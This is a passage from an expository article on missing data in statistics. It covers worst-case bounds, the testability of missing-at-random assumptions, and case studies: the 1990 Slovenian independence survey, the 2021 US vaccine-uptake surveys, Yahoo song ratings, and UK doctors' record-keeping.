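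Many researchers find the bounds too wide to be worth reporting. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a related worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran thought the errors it allowed for were too large to be useful. The benefits office can't work out how many advisers to hire from a range of 50 points, but it can still make some decisions. If it would open a support service for as few as 150 people, the lower bound of 160 is enough to justify one. For other quantities, the bounds may be useless. If even a few values are missing, the average of a variable with no upper limit, such as income, has no upper bound, although the share of people below a given income does.

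Manski answers the complaint about width by arguing that a wide range is better than a single number that depends on an unbelievable assumption. He holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. He considers MAR rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. Analysts can instead choose from many assumptions that are weaker than MAR but still narrow the range. For example, if staff are confident that people who miss appointments are at least as likely to need help as those who attend, the range narrows to 32% to 66%. That assumption is correct here, but staff could not confirm it from the file.

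Another option is to assume that several groups share the same true rate and keep only the values that are possible for all of them. Manski imagines three doctors whose records are consistent with patient survival rates of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If the true survival rate is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must be between 50% and 60%. This works only when the ranges differ. In the benefits file, women and men both have a range of 16% to 66%, so combining them doesn't narrow the range.

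Even adding the housing column would not narrow the worst-case bounds. The range would be 16% to 96% for people in unstable housing and 16% to 36% for the rest, which again averages to 16% to 66%. Getting the correct answer of 50% also required assuming that need did not affect attendance within each housing group, which recording housing makes believable but does not prove.

### Which assumptions recorded data can test

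Because the answer depends heavily on assumptions, it matters which ones an analyst can check. Mohan and Pearl (2018) study this in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* by drawing the assumptions as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects and a separate node for whether each value is missing. In the benefits example, arrows run from housing to need and from housing to whether need is recorded, but no arrow runs from need to whether it is recorded. Statisticians call that kind of arrow self-censoring. It would appear, for example, if people with very high or very low incomes declined to state them.

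Mohan and Pearl prove that an analyst can't use the data to test whether a value is unrelated to its own missingness, whatever other columns the analyst takes into account. A test would require comparing the recorded values with the missing ones. An analyst can compare recorded values with filled-in ones instead, but if the filling-in method assumed no relation, the comparison will show none.

MCAR is easier to test. If blanks occur purely by chance, they should be equally common among women and men, so a single complete column is enough for a check. The audit by sex is such a check. A failure would have ruled out MCAR, but the data passed, which shows only that the blanks are unrelated to sex.

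Whether data can contradict MAR depends on how MAR is defined. Mohan and Pearl use a strict version, in which whether a value is missing may depend only on complete columns. They prove that data can contradict this version if at least two columns have missing values, but not if only one does. The benefits file has one incomplete column, so it cannot be used to test this version.

Suppose, though, that staff also ask about rent arrears at a second appointment, and that attendance again depends only on housing, at the same rates. Among the 500 people whose need is on record, 340 also have an answer about arrears, and 80 of those, or 24%, need help. The other 160 have no answer about arrears, and 80 of them, or 50%, need help. Under the strict version of MAR, the two rates would be the same apart from chance. An analyst could therefore tell that this assumption was wrong without knowing about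 the housing column, but could not tell from this test what was missing or how large the error was.

A more permissive analyst could still defend MAR. Under Rubin's original definition, the chance that a person's answer about arrears is missing may depend on their recorded answer about need, and by the theorem of Molenberghs and colleagues, some model of this kind will fit. *On the testability of the CAR assumption* (Cator, 2004) reports a 1997 proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that, in their setting, any data would be consistent with this sort of assumption if the variable of interest had finitely many possible values. Their assumption, coarsening at random (CAR), extends MAR to cases where the analyst knows only a range that contains each value.

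Cator found exceptions outside that setting. Suppose each person visits a doctor once during a year, and the record shows only the date and whether a permanent disease has begun. Coarsening at random then requires the date of the visit to be unrelated to the date of onset. Nobody recovers, so if most people who came early in the year were already ill, most people who came later should be ill too. Cator shows that under this assumption, the share of all people who came in the first half and were ill, multiplied by the share who came in the second half and were healthy, cannot exceed 1/16. If both shares were 40%, the product would be 0.16 and the assumption would be false, perhaps because people went to the doctor early when they felt ill. Data within the limit don't verify the assumption, because other mechanisms can produce them too.

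Nabi and Bhattacharya (2022), in *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models*, found further assumptions that data can test. In one of their models, people answer two questions in order. The first answer is missing purely by chance, and whether the second is missing depends only on what was recorded for the first, including a blank. With two yes/no questions, each answer can be recorded as yes, no or blank. This gives nine possible records per person, and therefore eight proportions that can vary freely. The model has only seven adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit every possible dataset.

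The restriction is that people who skipped the first question should have the same second answers, on average, as people who answered it. Comparing the recorded second answers directly would mislead, because second answers are also selectively missing. Nabi and Bhattacharya therefore weight each recorded second answer by one divided by its estimated chance of being recorded, then compare the groups.

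An extended version of this test was tried on simulated data with four variables, using 100 datasets at each sample size from 1,000 to 15,000. The test usually accepted the model when it was true, even if only 6% of people had complete records. When the model was false, the test rejected it more reliably as the share of complete records rose, and almost always rejected it at 80%.

The same paper shows the limits of such tests. In the "no self-censoring" model, the chance that a value is missing may depend on any of the other variables but not on the value itself. This assumption is enough to produce a single answer, but it places no restriction on the recorded data. Any dataset will therefore fit the model, including one in which people hide their answers because of what those answers are.

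Models that give a single answer for MNAR data generally assume that the variables in the dataset, if complete, would explain why values go missing. In *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"*, Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) find it much more plausible that other, unmeasured causes affect both a value and whether it is recorded. Housing is such a cause in the benefits example. They ask whether statisticians make the usual assumption because they believe it or because they want "identification for identification's sake". They suggest repeating an analysis under many different models to see how much the answer changes. This is sensible, but if all the models leave out the same cause, their answers could agree and still be wrong.

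### What extra information can settle

Under self-censoring, the graph alone never provides a single answer, according to Nabi and colleagues, but further facts or assumptions sometimes do. In Mohan and Pearl's example, people's incomes affect whether they report them, and a complete column shows whether they have enough work experience. The same method works for the benefits office if it has a complete column that is related to need but, among people with the same need, unrelated to whether staff recorded that need.

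Suppose the office knows which of its claimants have used a food bank, and that 40% have. Among people with recorded answers, 70% of those in need have used one and 10% of the others. If those two rates also hold for people with blanks, then

0.7 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.4

and p is 50%, the correct figure. Sex is useless for this purpose. Half of the people in need are women, and so are half of the others, so the equation becomes 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5, which is true for every p.

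The food bank calculation relies on the untested assumption that equally needy people use food banks at the same rate whatever their housing. If people in unstable housing use them more, the rates among the recorded claimants will be too low for everyone else, and the estimate of need will be too high. Another approach uses repeated measurements. *Selecting among Missingness Models for Sequential Outcomes with Nonignorable Nonresponse* (2026) considers two outcomes measured in order, where the value of at least one affects whether it is recorded. It gives conditions for a single answer when either the first outcome's value or whether it was recorded has no direct effect on whether the second is recorded.

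The most direct remedy is to collect some of the missing answers. Mohan and Pearl mention studies that trace a random sample of the people who did not respond. If the benefits office visited 50 of the 500 claimants with blanks and got an answer from each, about 34 would be expected to need help under the true model, compared with 16 under its MAR counterpart. The two models fit the original file equally well, but 50 visits would almost certainly distinguish them.

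## Comparisons with a total that later became known

The benefits office could learn about its missing answers by visiting some of the claimants. Sometimes a later vote or official count reveals the true total, and analysts can measure how far off their estimates were. They have done this for an opinion survey taken before Slovenia's independence vote and for surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States.

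### The Slovenian independence plebiscite

On 23 December 1990, Slovenians voted on whether their republic should become independent. (Molenberghs and colleagues misdate the vote to 1991.) Turnout was 93.3%, and 88.5% of everyone on the electoral roll voted yes, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Invalid ballot papers casted at the plebiscite for the Slovenian independence* (2022). The share of the whole roll matters because the authorities treated not voting as a no.

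About four weeks earlier, the Slovenian Public Opinion Survey had asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence, whether they favoured secession from Yugoslavia, and whether they would attend the plebiscite. The first two questions differed because Slovenia could have become independent within a confederation. Many people answered "don't know". Each of them would end up counting as a yes or a no, so statisticians treat these answers as missing values. Goetghebeur, Molenberghs and Kenward (1999), in *Sense and sensitivity when intended data are missing*, give the full data, which yield these counts for two of the questions:

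| | Favours independence | Opposes it | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will attend | 1,439 | 78 | 159 |
| Will not attend | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Don't know | 144 | 54 | 136 |

The simplest estimate uses only the 1,454 people who answered all three questions. Of these, 1,349 (92.8%) favoured independence and planned to attend. But the yes share of the full sample can be at most 90.5%, because 196 people opposed independence or planned to stay at home, and either answer counts as a no. The simple estimate exceeds this maximum because it drops people who answered only one question, even when that answer was enough to count them as a no.

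At the other extreme, only the 1,439 people in the top left cell were certain to count as a yes, so the worst-case bounds are 69.4% and 90.5%. The difference between the bounds comes from the 439 people, in groups of 159, 144 and 136, who could have counted as either a yes or a no.

In 1995, Rubin, Stern and Vehovar estimated how these people would vote. Assuming MAR, they got 89.2% from the two questions in the table and 88.3% when they also used the answers about secession. They also tried one MNAR model, in which a person's opinion on a question affected whether they answered it, and got 78.2%. The actual result was 88.5%, within a point of both MAR estimates and about ten points above the MNAR estimate.

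Molenberghs and colleagues fitted nine further models, whose estimates of the yes share ranged from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of the nine reproduce every count in the table exactly, yet their estimates are 74.1%, 76.4%, 81.9% and 86.7%. By the equal-fit theorem, these four have a MAR counterpart that also fits perfectly and gives 89.2%. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (Verbeke, Molenberghs and Beunckens, 2008) shows how such models fill in the missing data. The table below gives the number of people counted as a yes under each model.

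| What affects whether people answer | Of the 159 unsure about independence | Of the 144 unsure about attending | Of the 136 unsure about both | Estimated yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only recorded answers (MAR) | 148 | 142 | 121 | 89.2% |
| For each question, the answer to the other one | 151 | 142 | 67 | 86.7% |
| For both questions, the opinion on independence | 3 | 142 | 0 | 76.4% |

The last model treats nearly everyone who was unsure about independence as an opponent, using the same kind of reasoning as the food bank calculation. Among people who gave an opinion on independence and said whether they would attend, about 1% of supporters and 17% of opponents planned to stay at home. Among those who answered "don't know" about independence, 17% planned to stay at home, the same rate as opponents. They may have been opponents who kept quiet, which was a reasonable suspicion in a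 country where support for independence was overwhelming. They may also have been undecided and less inclined to vote for that reason. The survey answers alone could not distinguish between the two explanations.

A model's fit to the recorded answers was not a reliable guide to its accuracy. Of the nine models, the one that came closest to the actual result estimated 88.4% but fitted the recorded answers poorly.

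Rubin, Stern and Vehovar concluded that MAR is a plausible assumption for careful surveys like this one. Molenberghs and colleagues agree that it is a sensible main choice, and note that the MAR counterparts of all nine models gave answers between 89.15% and 89.20%. As with the benefits data, that agreement is weak evidence, because all nine counterparts assume MAR. The comparison with the vote is better evidence, and it can also be made for the share who stayed at home. Goetghebeur and colleagues report that 6.5% of eligible voters counted as a no because they stayed at home (the official turnout implies 6.7%). The MAR models had estimated 4.2% and 4.3%, about a third too low, and the MNAR model 12.2%. MAR was again closer, but it was less accurate for this share than for the yes share.

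People could also have changed their minds during the four weeks before the vote. If some who were undecided in November decided to support independence in December, a model could have estimated their November opinions correctly and still been wrong about the result.

### Sensitivity analysis

Without the result of the vote, an analyst would have had no way to choose among the models that fitted perfectly. Analysts usually respond to this problem with a sensitivity analysis, recomputing the answer under several assumptions about the missing data to see how much it changes. The analysis is most useful when it shows which assumption would change a conclusion.

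Analysts can state such assumptions in two main ways. A selection model starts with the whole population and specifies how a person's true value affects the chance that it is recorded, so that P(Y, R) = P(Y) × P(R | Y). A pattern-mixture model divides people by whether their value was recorded, as in the proof of the equal-fit theorem, and specifies how the two groups differ.

Goetghebeur and colleagues give a small example from Kenya. Of 787 pregnant women in a study of HIV, 52 tested positive, 699 tested negative and 36 had no known result. The share infected must therefore lie between 6.6% and 11.2%. To explore that range with a selection model, let λ be the chance that an uninfected woman's result is recorded, divided by the same chance for an infected woman. Then

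share infected = 52λ / (699 + 52λ)

If λ is 1, the data are MAR and the estimate is 6.9%. If infected women were less likely to have a recorded result, λ is above 1 and the estimate rises. Suppose a health ministry would expand treatment if at least 10% of pregnant women were infected. The estimate reaches 10% when λ is about 1.5, which would mean the study recorded results for 99% of uninfected women but only 66% of infected ones.

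In a pattern-mixture model, the same turning point is reached when 27 of the 36 women without a result are infected, or 75%, compared with 7% of the women whose results are known. The two descriptions are equivalent, but a nurse who knows why women missed the test may find one easier to judge, so translating between them can help. *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model* (2024) does this for one widely used pattern-mixture model. In a third family, shared-parameter models, an unrecorded trait affects both the value and whether it is recorded, as housing did for the benefits claimants.

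In the Slovenian survey, the 1,439 certain yes voters were already 69% of the sample, so the conclusion that most of the sample would count as a yes doesn't depend on any assumption about the undecided. A forecast of at least 80% would have needed 221 of the 439 uncertain people, or just over half, to count as a yes. Under the MAR model 94% of them do, compared with only 33% under the model that treats the undecided as silent opponents. A government that needed to know whether support would reach 80% would have had to judge which model was more believable.

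Analysts can also leave part of a model unspecified and report every answer it allows. Goetghebeur and colleagues call this range an interval of ignorance. Adding sampling error at both ends gives an interval of uncertainty. For a model of the Slovenian data with one unspecified number, Verbeke and colleagues report an interval of ignorance from 76.6% to 88.3%, which just misses the actual result. The interval of uncertainty, from 71.5% to 92.0%, includes it. A sensitivity analysis can miss the true value if it considers too narrow a range of assumptions.

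### The vaccine surveys of 2021

In early 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Researchers could check the results against counts of doses that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled from state and local authorities. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three surveys with the CDC's count of first doses.

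| Survey | Typical number of responses | How people were invited | Main fields used in weighting | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Through Facebook, from its active users | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | By text and email, from a list of addresses | Age, sex, race, education, state, household size | 14 points |
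| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | From a panel recruited by post | Age, gender, race, education, region, income; party in some rounds | 4.2 points |

The Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) gives the Facebook survey's estimate as 70%, compared with the CDC's 53%. The usual formula for a random sample gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points for 250,000 responses. The smallest survey had much wider margins, which contained the CDC's figure in 10 of its 11 rounds.

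Part of the Facebook survey's error came from groups that an ordinary audit would have flagged. People with no education beyond high school made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the survey's sample, even after weighting. They were less likely to be vaccinated than college graduates, so underrepresenting them raised the estimate.

The Household Pulse is a harder case for auditors because it overestimated vaccination by 14 points even though its weighted sample had the correct share of people with no education beyond high school (39%) and a racial make-up close to the population's. Matching on education and race did not make the respondents resemble the people who did not respond.

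Bradley and colleagues suggest that political party may explain some of the difference, because it is related to both vaccination and answering surveys. Neither of the large surveys recorded party. Federal census agencies may not ask about political preference, and there is no undisputed count of party support among all adults to compare a sample with. The researchers also suspect that rural people were underrepresented, because neither survey weighted by areas smaller than a state.

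How a survey recruited people seems to have mattered more than how it weighted them. Bradley and colleagues reweighted the answers from one March round of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, to roughly match the Facebook survey's method. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's estimate was 11 points too high at the time. The Axios–Ipsos panel also supplied tablets and internet access to members who had none. When the researchers removed the 21 members in that round who had received this help, its estimate rose by half a point.

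Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys in Germany with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points. Twenty-four of the surveys were significantly too high and five were significantly too low, so an analyst who adjusted every estimate downward would make some of them worse.

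### Meng's identity

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula that separates the error of a sample average into three parts:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population whose answers were recorded, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population. For a yes-or-no question, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share of yes answers, so it is never more than 0.5. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation between a person's answer and whether it was recorded, and it is positive if people whose answer is yes are more likely than others to be in the data.

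The formula is an identity, so it holds for any sample, regardless of why people are missing. The average among recorded people differs from the true average by the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of R. Dividing by f gives the formula.

The example of the benefits claimants provides a check on the formula. Staff recorded half of the answers, so f is 0.5 and the middle term is 1. Half of the claimants needed help, so σ is 0.5. The correlation is −0.36, and it is negative because people in need were less likely to have a recorded answer. The product is −0.36 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.18, which is the 18-point error found earlier.

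The number of people recorded enters the formula only as part of f, so the error stayed at 18 points when the example grew to a million claimants. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that for a truly random sample the correlation is zero on average. Chance makes it slightly positive or negative, typically by only about 1/√N, where N is the population size, which is small enough to offset a large middle term. When people's answers affect whether they respond, the correlation can be larger than that.

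Bradley and colleagues use the identity to calculate how large a random sample would be expected to have the same error:

equivalent random sample = (f / (1 − f)) / ρ²

For the benefits office, this is 1 / 0.36², or about 8. Its 500 recorded answers are no better for estimating need than answers from 8 claimants chosen at random. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as useful for estimating the national vaccination rate as responses from fewer than 10 randomly chosen adults. A correlation of only about 0.01 was enough to cause this because only about one adult in a thousand responded each week, which made the middle term about 32.

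More responses help when they come disproportionately from the kinds of people who were missing. The middle term of the identity shrinks as f grows, which reduces the error if the correlation stays the same. But if a campaign had doubled everyone's chance of responding, vaccinated people would have remained just as overrepresented and the estimate would not have changed. The correlation would have grown enough to offset the smaller middle term.

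Election results are another kind of known total. *Six Statistical Senses* gives a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump in 2016 and being recorded in pre-election surveys. About 2.3 million people, roughly 1% of eligible voters, had answered those surveys, but the surveys estimated Trump's share only about as accurately as a random sample of 400 voters would have if all of them had answered truthfully.

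*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a correlation of about −0.0044 for Trump in a 2024 poll, or −0.0030 after allowing for who actually voted. The error in Trump's share, relative to the error expected from a random sample, grew with the square root of the number of voters in a state, as the identity predicts when the correlation is the same in every state. If the correlation stays similar from one election to the next, pollsters could use the last result to judge how wrong the next poll might be, but they could confirm that it had stayed similar only after the election.

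### Why MAR worked in one case and weighting failed in the other

Weighting by age, race or education assumes that the data are MAR given those fields. The Household Pulse results show that either this assumption was badly wrong for vaccination or the answers had some other problem. In the Slovenian case, however, an estimate that assumed MAR came within a percentage point of the actual result.

One difference is that the Slovenian survey was missing a much smaller share of answers than the two large vaccine surveys. In Slovenia, the 439 uncertain people were 21% of the sample, so assumptions about their answers could change the sample's yes share by at most 21 points. Andridge (2023) notes in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* that fewer than 10% of the people invited to the vaccine surveys responded. With over 90% of the answers missing, the worst-case bounds are more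 than 90 points wide, and the estimate depends almost entirely on what is assumed about the people who didn't respond.

The analysts also knew more about the missing Slovenian answers, because each person had a record and 93% of the sample had answered at least one of the two main questions. A person who plans to attend and favours secession but is unsure about independence has already given strong hints about their vote. In the vaccine surveys, people who ignored the invitation had no record at all. The analysts might know the age and education of Americans in general, but these are much weaker clues to whether a particular nonrespondent had been vaccinated.

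The Slovenian result supports MAR for a modest number of blanks among people who answered closely related questions. The analyses covered only the 2,074 people in the sample, so they are not evidence that people who never took part in a survey resemble those who did.

Andridge reanalysed both vaccine surveys with pattern-mixture models that allow vaccination itself to affect whether people respond. This sensitivity analysis could have shown users that the estimates were too high and given useful bounds on the error. There was also reason to try it beforehand, since people opposed to vaccines might well avoid a survey about the pandemic.

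### What an official count leaves open

The CDC's figures show how far each survey's estimate was from the count, but not why. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), written on behalf of the group that ran the Facebook survey, makes this point and suggests that some respondents may have said they were vaccinated when they weren't. The two large surveys asked almost the same direct question, whereas Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had been vaccinated and let them answer that they themselves had been. An unvaccinated person might find it easier to be honest if they could say that a relative had been vaccinated. The paper offers this only as a possibility, and nobody had tested it by putting the different questions to the same population.

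They also imagine a survey in which only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and answer no. If half the population is vaccinated, the survey's estimate of 50% is correct even though every unvaccinated person is missing. Agreement with a known total therefore doesn't prove that a dataset has no gaps. Bradley and colleagues accept that the correlation they calculate reflects both who responded and errors in their answers.

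Reinhart and Tibshirani's other example shows how an error can grow without any change in who responds. In it, half the population is wary of vaccines. These people are half as likely as the rest to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey, so they make up 20% of respondents. When 20% of the less wary half have been vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When 80% of the less wary half have been vaccinated, the true rate is 60% and the survey estimate is 72%, so the error has grown from 3 points to 12. Bradley and colleagues likewise warn that a rising correlation need not mean that response behaviour has changed.

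The two groups disagree more about what the survey was still useful for. Its operators designed it to detect local rises in illness quickly, and a constant error does little to hinder such detection. By early May 2021 it ranked the states by vaccination rate fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the CDC's figures. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated that even in late March, when the ranking was poor, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. Bradley and colleagues reply that the survey's operators had themselves published national vaccination estimates, and that both large surveys exaggerated how quickly vaccination was rising. On the evidence, the survey was useful for ranking states once their rates differed more, but its national percentage was seriously misleading.

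The official count also has gaps. The CDC revised its figures as late reports arrived, which could change an initial estimate by about 5%. Some places, including Texas, did not supply ages, and at the peak about 10% of recorded vaccinations had no age. Bradley and colleagues assumed that adults made up the same share of these vaccinations as of the rest. When they recalculated the errors assuming the CDC's figures were off by 5% in either direction, the Facebook survey's estimate was still 14 to 20 percentage points too high.

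Vaccination was also unusual in having an official count. The same surveys asked unvaccinated people whether they would accept a vaccine, and at the end of March the Facebook survey's state estimates of willingness were on average 8.5 percentage points lower than the Household Pulse's. Nobody counts willingness, so there is no total to check either survey against. Bradley and colleagues argue that an error in one answer is enough to show that a sample is unrepresentative, but it doesn't give the size or direction of the errors in other answers. In the Household Pulse, for example, Black respondents were less likely than White respondents to have been vaccinated but more likely to be willing, so a survey with too few Black respondents could overstate vaccination and understate willingness.

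Since June 2021, the American survey panel AP–NORC has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC's vaccination figures. This removes the error in its vaccination estimate by design. It may also improve estimates closely related to vaccination, but the panel can no longer use the CDC's figures as an independent check on its sample.

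## Experiments in which the full data were known

The official vaccination count showed that a survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high, but not whose answers were missing or why. Some researchers have designed experiments in which they know the individual values that a dataset would normally lack. They have asked people for opinions they had not volunteered, written the facts into a script for actors, or hidden part of a complete dataset.

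### Songs that listeners did not choose to rate

A recommender system suggests songs, films or products, often by predicting how a person would rate items they have not rated. Its data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and typically 95% to 99% of the cells are blank. The standard methods assume the absent ratings are missing at random (MAR).

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2007) tested this assumption on users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could give the song that was playing one to five stars, and the service used their ratings to decide what to play them. For three weeks in 2006, users who clicked a link in the player could answer a survey and then rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. The main analysis covers 5,400 participants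 who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs in normal use. The researchers could therefore compare these participants' ratings of songs they had chosen to rate with their ratings of randomly selected songs from the same list.

Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. The survey setting does not seem to have made people rate more harshly. In about 1,700 cases a participant had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well.

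In the survey, 64.85% of users said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. While 94% said they "very often" rate a song they love when they hear it, and 78% said the same of songs they hate, only 37% did for songs they feel neutral about. In a later review in *Recommender Systems*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) attributed this to the design of the service, in which rating was a listener's only way to influence the music. People therefore had a reason to rate songs they loved or hated and little reason to rate the rest.

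The random ratings also let the researchers estimate the missingness mechanism, which ordinary data can't provide. For each number of stars v,

P(recorded | rating is v) = P(recorded and rating is v) / P(rating is v)

The numerator comes from the ratings people chose to give, and the denominator comes from the random ratings. The researchers made their estimates using 400 participants whom they kept out of the rest of the experiment. The table below gives these estimates and applies them to a hypothetical listener who would give each star rating to 200 of the 1,000 songs.

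| Listener's true rating | Chance that it is recorded | Songs with this true rating | Ratings expected on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 0.014 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Two stars | 0.011 | 200 | 2.2 |
| Three stars | 0.027 | 200 | 5.4 |
| Four stars | 0.063 | 200 | 12.6 |
| Five stars | 0.225 | 200 | 45.0 |

This listener's true average is 3 stars, but the average of the 68 or so recorded ratings would be about 4.4.

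The low figure for one-star songs is consistent with the survey, in which people said they often rate songs they hate. The survey asked about songs people had heard, while the estimates also reflect the chance of hearing a song at all, and LaunchCast tended to play people what they liked. That tendency complicates the case against MAR, because if the service chose songs using ratings already on record, some of the selection depended on recorded data, which MAR allows. Marlin and colleagues accept that the difference between the two sets of ratings is not conclusive by itself. Together with the survey answers, it is strong evidence that the ratings were missing not at random (MNAR).

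### Predicting ratings with and without the mechanism

The researchers next measured how much the mechanism affected prediction. They trained models on about 218,000 ratings that 10,000 users had chosen to give, then tested them on 50,000 random ratings from 5,000 of those users. The models sorted users into groups with similar tastes. A model that ignored the mechanism was wrong by 1.21 stars on average. One that included the five probabilities in the table was wrong by 0.71 stars, a reduction of 41%. Adding more groups to the first model made its predictions slightly worse, because the model then matched the self-selected ratings more closely.

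The usual test, which checks how well a model predicts recorded ratings held back from training, would not have revealed the problem. Marlin and colleagues imagine a service that records only five-star ratings. A model trained on them would predict five stars for everything and make no errors on the held-back ratings, even if every unrated item deserved one star.

The 41% gain depended on the random ratings from the 400 held-out participants. In a second experiment, the researchers used the five probabilities only as a starting point and let the model revise them as it learned from the self-selected ratings. This model still did better than one that ignored the mechanism, but it never came close to 0.71, even when the researchers gave the starting probabilities the weight of 100,000 observations. That weight is small compared with the 10 million user-song pairs in the training data. The model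 ended up treating almost every unrated song as a two-star song. This pattern can reinforce itself. If two-star songs seem to be rarely rated, an unrated song is probably a two-star song, and each unrated song counted this way makes two-star songs seem even less likely to be rated.

Learning the mechanism from self-selected ratings can be useful. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) tested two models that learned it this way, without the estimates from the 400 participants. Both predicted ratings of randomly chosen songs better than three models that assumed MAR. But on songs that users had chosen to rate, the best MAR model was significantly more accurate than both. A company without random ratings to test on would therefore have picked the MAR model, even though it was worse at predicting ratings of randomly chosen songs.

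### Small random samples as a remedy

The 400 held-out participants supplied 4,000 random ratings, fewer than 2% of the number of self-selected ratings in the training data. These were enough because the researchers needed to estimate only five probabilities: the chance that a listener rates a song, for each number of stars they would give it. The researchers had to assume that this chance didn't otherwise depend on the song or the listener. One of the two models in Marlin and Zemel let the chance vary by song, because a service promotes some songs more than others, and this model predicted random ratings slightly better.

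In *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, Li and Zheng (2023) describe random ratings as the gold standard but costly and scarce. To collect them, a service has to show people items they may not like. Li and Zheng also warn that using a few random ratings to correct a model of the missing-data mechanism can fail if the model has the wrong form, or if some unrecorded factor affects both people's opinions and what they rate. Their method alternates between correcting the model and reweighting the self-selected ratings. *ConAlign* (2026) also combines the two kinds of data. It trains on 70% of the self-selected ratings and half of the random ones, and keeps most of the remaining random ratings for testing.

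Few public datasets include ratings of randomly chosen items, so researchers reuse the same ones. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) uses the Yahoo song ratings, collected twenty years earlier. It also uses Coat, in which 290 people each rated 24 coats of their own choice and 16 chosen at random, and KuaiRec, whose test data cover nearly every pairing of 1,411 users and 3,327 items.

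Choosing the items at random doesn't make the people a random sample. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) makes this point about Coat, where the small group of users limits what any result can show. The Yahoo study has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its 35,786 participants were volunteers, and the main analysis kept only the 5,400 who had rated enough of the songs. The songs came from those with at least 500 ratings. The experiment filled in missing values for fairly active listeners but provided no opinions from people who ignored the link or hardly ever rated anything.

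Without a random sample, an analyst has to rely on an assumption. Xie, Xue and Wang (2026), in *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data*, assume that there is no self-censoring after accounting for the other variables and certain hidden factors. Their example is a spinal tap for suspected Alzheimer's disease. The assumption is plausible there because doctors and patients decide on the procedure from earlier results and their own preferences, before anyone knows what the fluid will show. It is much less plausible for opinions, because people already know what they think of a song or a language model's answer when they decide whether to rate it.

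### Doctors' notes compared with a script

LaunchCast's listeners decided what to record about themselves, whereas in a clinic a doctor decides what to record about a patient, and the record system affects how much work that takes.

*Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* (Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney, 2021) compared what doctors recorded with what their patients could have told them. Thirty-four general practitioners in the UK each saw 12 actors playing patients. Every actor had a script of 34 to 56 facts, such as symptoms and risk factors, that together allowed only one correct diagnosis. The doctors used their usual record system for six of the actors. On another day, they saw the other six with an added program that suggested possible diagnoses and made it easier to enter codes.

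The large British research databases drawn from general practice contain coded data, in which each code is a term from a standard list. A symptom that a doctor describes only in free text may therefore never reach a researcher. Entering a code takes about 30 seconds in existing systems, and most doctors write their notes at the end of the consultation, often after the patient has left.

| Average per consultation | Usual system | With the added program |
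|---|---|---|
| Items noted | 12.15 | 15.73 |
| Items noted as codes | 2.15 | 12.39 |
| Items noted as free text | 10.00 | 3.34 |
| Share of noted items related to the doctor's own diagnosis | 71% | 63% |
| Share of codes related to the doctor's own diagnosis | 78% | 65% |

With the usual system, most consultations produced one code or none. The added program raised the number of codes almost sixfold, although the doctors and the set of scripts were the same. An analyst who compared the two sets of codes without knowing about the program might have concluded that the second group of patients had far more symptoms.

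The researchers asked five other general practitioners what a doctor might reasonably want to know when considering a diagnosis, and counted a fact as related to it if at least three agreed. The drop to 63% is better evidence of selective recording than the 71% share, which could arise because doctors ask about whatever bears on the illness they suspect. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that doctors who settle on a diagnosis early stop exploring alternatives, and that doctors who write up later tend to remember the facts that support their decision. The notes don't show which explanation applies, because facts the doctor never asked about and facts the doctor heard but left out are both missing.

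The experiment also can't show which part of the program made the difference, because the program both prompted doctors to consider other illnesses and reduced the work of coding. All the doctors used their usual system in the first session, so practice or familiarity with the study could explain some of the change.

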